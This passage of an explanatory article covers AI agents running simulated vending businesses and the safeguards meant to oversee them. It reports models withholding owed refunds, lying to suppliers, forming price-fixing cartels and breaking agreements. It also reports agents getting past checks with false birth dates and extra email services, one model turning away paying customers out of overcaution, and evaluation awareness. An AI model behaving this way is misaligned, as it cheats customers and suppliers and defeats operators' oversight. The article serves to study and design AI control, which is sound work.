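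Claude Opus 4.6 took the top score in February 2026, with an average final balance of about $8,017 according to Inc., 46% more than Gemini 3 Pro's $5,478. It made some of that money by cheating. In one case it promised a customer a $3.50 refund and, after reasoning about it, didn't send it. In Claude World's reproduction of Andon Labs' report, the model's own review of the year lists "refund avoidance" among its successful strategies and credits it with saving hundreds of dollars.

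Opus 4.6 also told a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", although it had also been buying from the supplier's competitors. The supplier cut its price by 40%. In other negotiations, the model invented quotes from rival suppliers to get better terms. In the Arena, it recruited all three of its own rivals into a price-fixing cartel.

### What later models did

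Andon Labs has kept testing new models, and their conduct has not steadily improved or worsened:

| Model | Reported | Average balance, playing alone | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 | Unpaid refunds, lies to suppliers, price-fixing |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | Well below Opus 4.7's $10,937 | Less price-fixing; no other deception found |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Also below Opus 4.7 | Started cartels, lied to a supplier |
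| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $11,182 | Cartels, broken agreements, lies to suppliers |
| GPT-6 Astra | By September 2026 | $15,515 | No lies found |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 2026 | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | $9,235 | Rejected cartels, lied to suppliers, refused refunds |

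The most profitable model in the table is also the most honest, so a model doesn't have to lie to do well. A model could also earn much more without lying. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year, four times Astra's result.

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Opus 5.5 clearly lied by this standard. It multiplied the prices it had agreed with one supplier by about 0.79 and sent the results to another supplier as its price history, listing a can of Coca-Cola that cost about $1.20 at $0.95. In another run, it was paying $1.35 per soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched that price.

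Opus 5 caused the most confusion in the press. It earned its $11,182 playing alone, but TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* and Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* both connect that figure to its treatment of rivals. In the Arena, where it did have rivals, it made about $7,000 and came second to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechFeed. It broke 11 agreements there, some by joining a price-fixing deal and then secretly undercutting the others. Customers benefited from the lower prices, but Opus 5 ignored their refund complaints.

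The models' reasoning gives some idea of what restrains them. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 considered whether anyone would report it for colluding, concluded that the rules didn't forbid collusion, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. When it did turn down a cartel, the reason seemed to be the risk of punishment. Earlier models more often said that collusion was wrong.

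Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the model formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another business simulation, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. It refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5 avoids misconduct that is easy to detect more than misconduct that does the most harm. If so, an operator that monitors payments closely but messages loosely should expect the agent to confine its dishonesty to messages.

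### The models know that it is a game

When a model recognizes that its customers are simulated, cheating them doesn't necessarily mean it would cheat real ones, just as people who lie in the board game Diplomacy don't necessarily lie at work. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because "customers are part of the simulation anyway".

A model that treats events as possible tests can also become too cautious. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Fable 5.2 questioned whether each event in its simulated year was a test. It recalled details from the paper about the benchmark, and when a supplier went out of business, it treated the closure as a possible trap. It placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices and finished twelfth on the benchmark.

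Models' awareness of being tested makes it hard to predict how they will act in a real shop. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice it made, compared with 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

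The excuse also holds only if the model judges correctly what is real, and Quinn's invoices went to real people. By December, Luna was running Andon Market on Fable 5.2. If one of the store's suppliers goes bankrupt, Luna may suspect a trap, and if a customer asks for a refund, Luna may decide that the customer doesn't exist.

### Why dishonest profit is harder to notice than generosity

An unpaid refund can be harder to notice than Claudius's giveaways. The giveaways took money from the operator's account, and the people who got free tungsten were happy to talk about it. When a refund goes unpaid, the shop keeps the customer's money, and each customer may think the missing $3.50 is a one-off mistake.

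Suppose two shops would each make $500 a month if they dealt fairly with everyone. One gives away $300 of goods and reports a profit of $200, while the other keeps $300 it owes in refunds and reports $800. An operator that looks only at profit will investigate the first shop and copy the second.

The remedies for generosity don't stop an agent from avoiding refunds, and some could make the problem worse. A minimum price has no effect on refunds. A manager agent focused only on profit, as Anthropic wanted Seymour Cash to be, would have good reason to approve of avoiding them. Comparing the agent's notes with the bank statement would also miss an unpaid refund if the agent never recorded that it owed one.

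An operator can take some decisions away from the agent. When a customer reports a faulty product, software could issue small refunds automatically and send larger claims to a person. It could also hold any email to a supplier that mentions a competing quote until the agent attaches the original. Cartels are easier to prevent because an agent running a shop rarely needs to write to its competitors, so the operator can block their addresses.

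### What newer models do better

The case for relaxing some safeguards is that newer models follow instructions better. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI describes a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it is allowed to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the public product's safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

Crude tricks also work less often. Vendo rejected the forged hotel letter, and later versions of Claudius quoted fewer prices below cost. GPT-6.2 Astra may have become too careful. It made 21 requests for human help across its five businesses and took the 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers.

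A newer model isn't always harder to fool. Opus 4.8 lied less than Opus 4.7 but sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers, including more than $9,000 in one run for a worthless upgrade to a "membership". Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8's long reasoning filled its context window more often, causing it to forget more. An operator that switched to Opus 4.8 because it was more honest would have needed a stricter spending cap.

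Making more purchases can also cancel out an improvement in reliability. An agent that breaks a rule once in every 1,000 purchases would do so about once every 50 days if it made 20 purchases a day, but about twice a day if it made 2,000.

### Three questions for each safeguard

The table applies the three questions to the main safeguards and to two of the accidental protections. A dagger (†) marks answers based on analysis that no trial has tested. The other answers rest on at least one incident or test, but that evidence is rarely conclusive.

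| Safeguard | If the agent is more skilled | If the agent wants to avoid it | With a hundred times as many actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented email addresses | Fails: a newer model found a real one | Fails: it can look addresses up † | Weakens: more guesses reach someone † |
| Websites' sign-up checks | Weaken: better tools get past them † | Fail: Neon gave false birth dates | Partly hold: email services blocked Quinn, which switched to invoices |
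| Instructions | Often work better: Astra kept to its target in OpenAI's test | Fail: nothing enforces them † | Weaken: rare lapses add up † |
| A manager on the same model | Unclear: both agents improve together † | Fails: the copies may cooperate † | Holds: software can run more copies † |
| Approval that the agent must request | Holds if the agent remembers to ask † | Fails: it can skip the request † | Fails: people can't read them all † |
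| Approval that software enforces | Weakens: errors are harder to spot † | Partly holds: it can mislead the reviewer but not skip the step † | Fails unless people review only some actions † |
| Withheld passwords and payment tools | Weaken: Quinn bought a second email service | Hold only if the operator controls every other route † | Hold: there is nothing to review † |
| A bank limit on total spending | Holds for cash, not for debts † | Holds for cash, not for invoices to strangers † | Holds: the bank checks every payment † |
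| Monitoring by other models | Weakens: mistakes are subtler † | Weakens: it can hide its intentions † | Holds, but costs more † |
| A human legal employer | Holds: the agent can't end a contract by itself † | Holds, unless it misleads the employer † | Weakens: more staff, more decisions † |

How well instructions work depends on the model that receives them, but they are still worth writing because most of the agents in these experiments weren't trying to disobey.

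Human approval depends on the reviewer's time and understanding. More capable agents demand more of both, because they do more and their mistakes look more sensible. A reviewer who knows that the café has no stove can easily question an order for 120 eggs. A clause on page nine of an electricity contract is harder to question, and the agent that chose the contract may also have written the summary that the reviewer reads.

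Bank limits, withheld passwords and a human employer operate outside the conversation, but they can still fail. Claudius's fake email tool worked because Claudius had no other way to send a message, but Quinn had a whole computer and could pay for new services. An agent with a phone line could also call the bank and ask it to raise the limit, so the bank should accept that request only from a named person.

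### Is human oversight "a mirage"?

Andon Labs, which considers the safety of human oversight "a mirage", researches and applies AI control in its own businesses, according to its Y Combinator profile. Researchers in AI control look for safeguards that work even if the model is trying to get round them.

Andon Labs has good reason to doubt human oversight, given the review load. If a company advertises that a person approves everything, but that person has 14 seconds per decision, its customers are less safe than the advertising suggests. Competition makes this worse, because a rival that drops the reviewer can answer faster and charge less. People also get used to approving, and after 500 sensible requests in a row, few people would read the next one with much suspicion.

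Models that monitor other models can work at any hour and don't get bored, but they can only catch what they can observe. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

After Opus 5's results in July, an Andon Labs co-founder said that even the most advanced models can't be trusted to run real businesses without human supervision, according to Retail Systems. This is consistent with the slogan if supervision is necessary today but won't be enough later. It is harder to reconcile with selling a platform for businesses that run without people.

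One argument for keeping human approval is its record. A person had to place the order for the $5 MacBooks, and a person stopped the email to MIT. People also know things that aren't in the agent's context window, such as what a street looks like or whether a colleague is joking. When something goes wrong, an outsider can complain to a person, who can apologise, pay compensation or lose their job. An agent can write an apology but has no money of its own for compensation.

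Human approval also doesn't have to cover every decision. If a café grows a hundredfold, its milk orders will grow with it, but it won't need a hundred times as many permits. Bank limits and approved supplier lists can control routine purchases like milk, while people approve decisions that are rare, hard to undo or risky for outsiders, such as contracts, dismissals and letters to the police. The software should sort decisions by recipient, amount and length of commitment, because an agent trying to finish a task quickly might describe a three-year contract as a routine purchase. Even a shop that makes 2,000 purchases a day may sign only one lease in three years, so someone would have time to read it.
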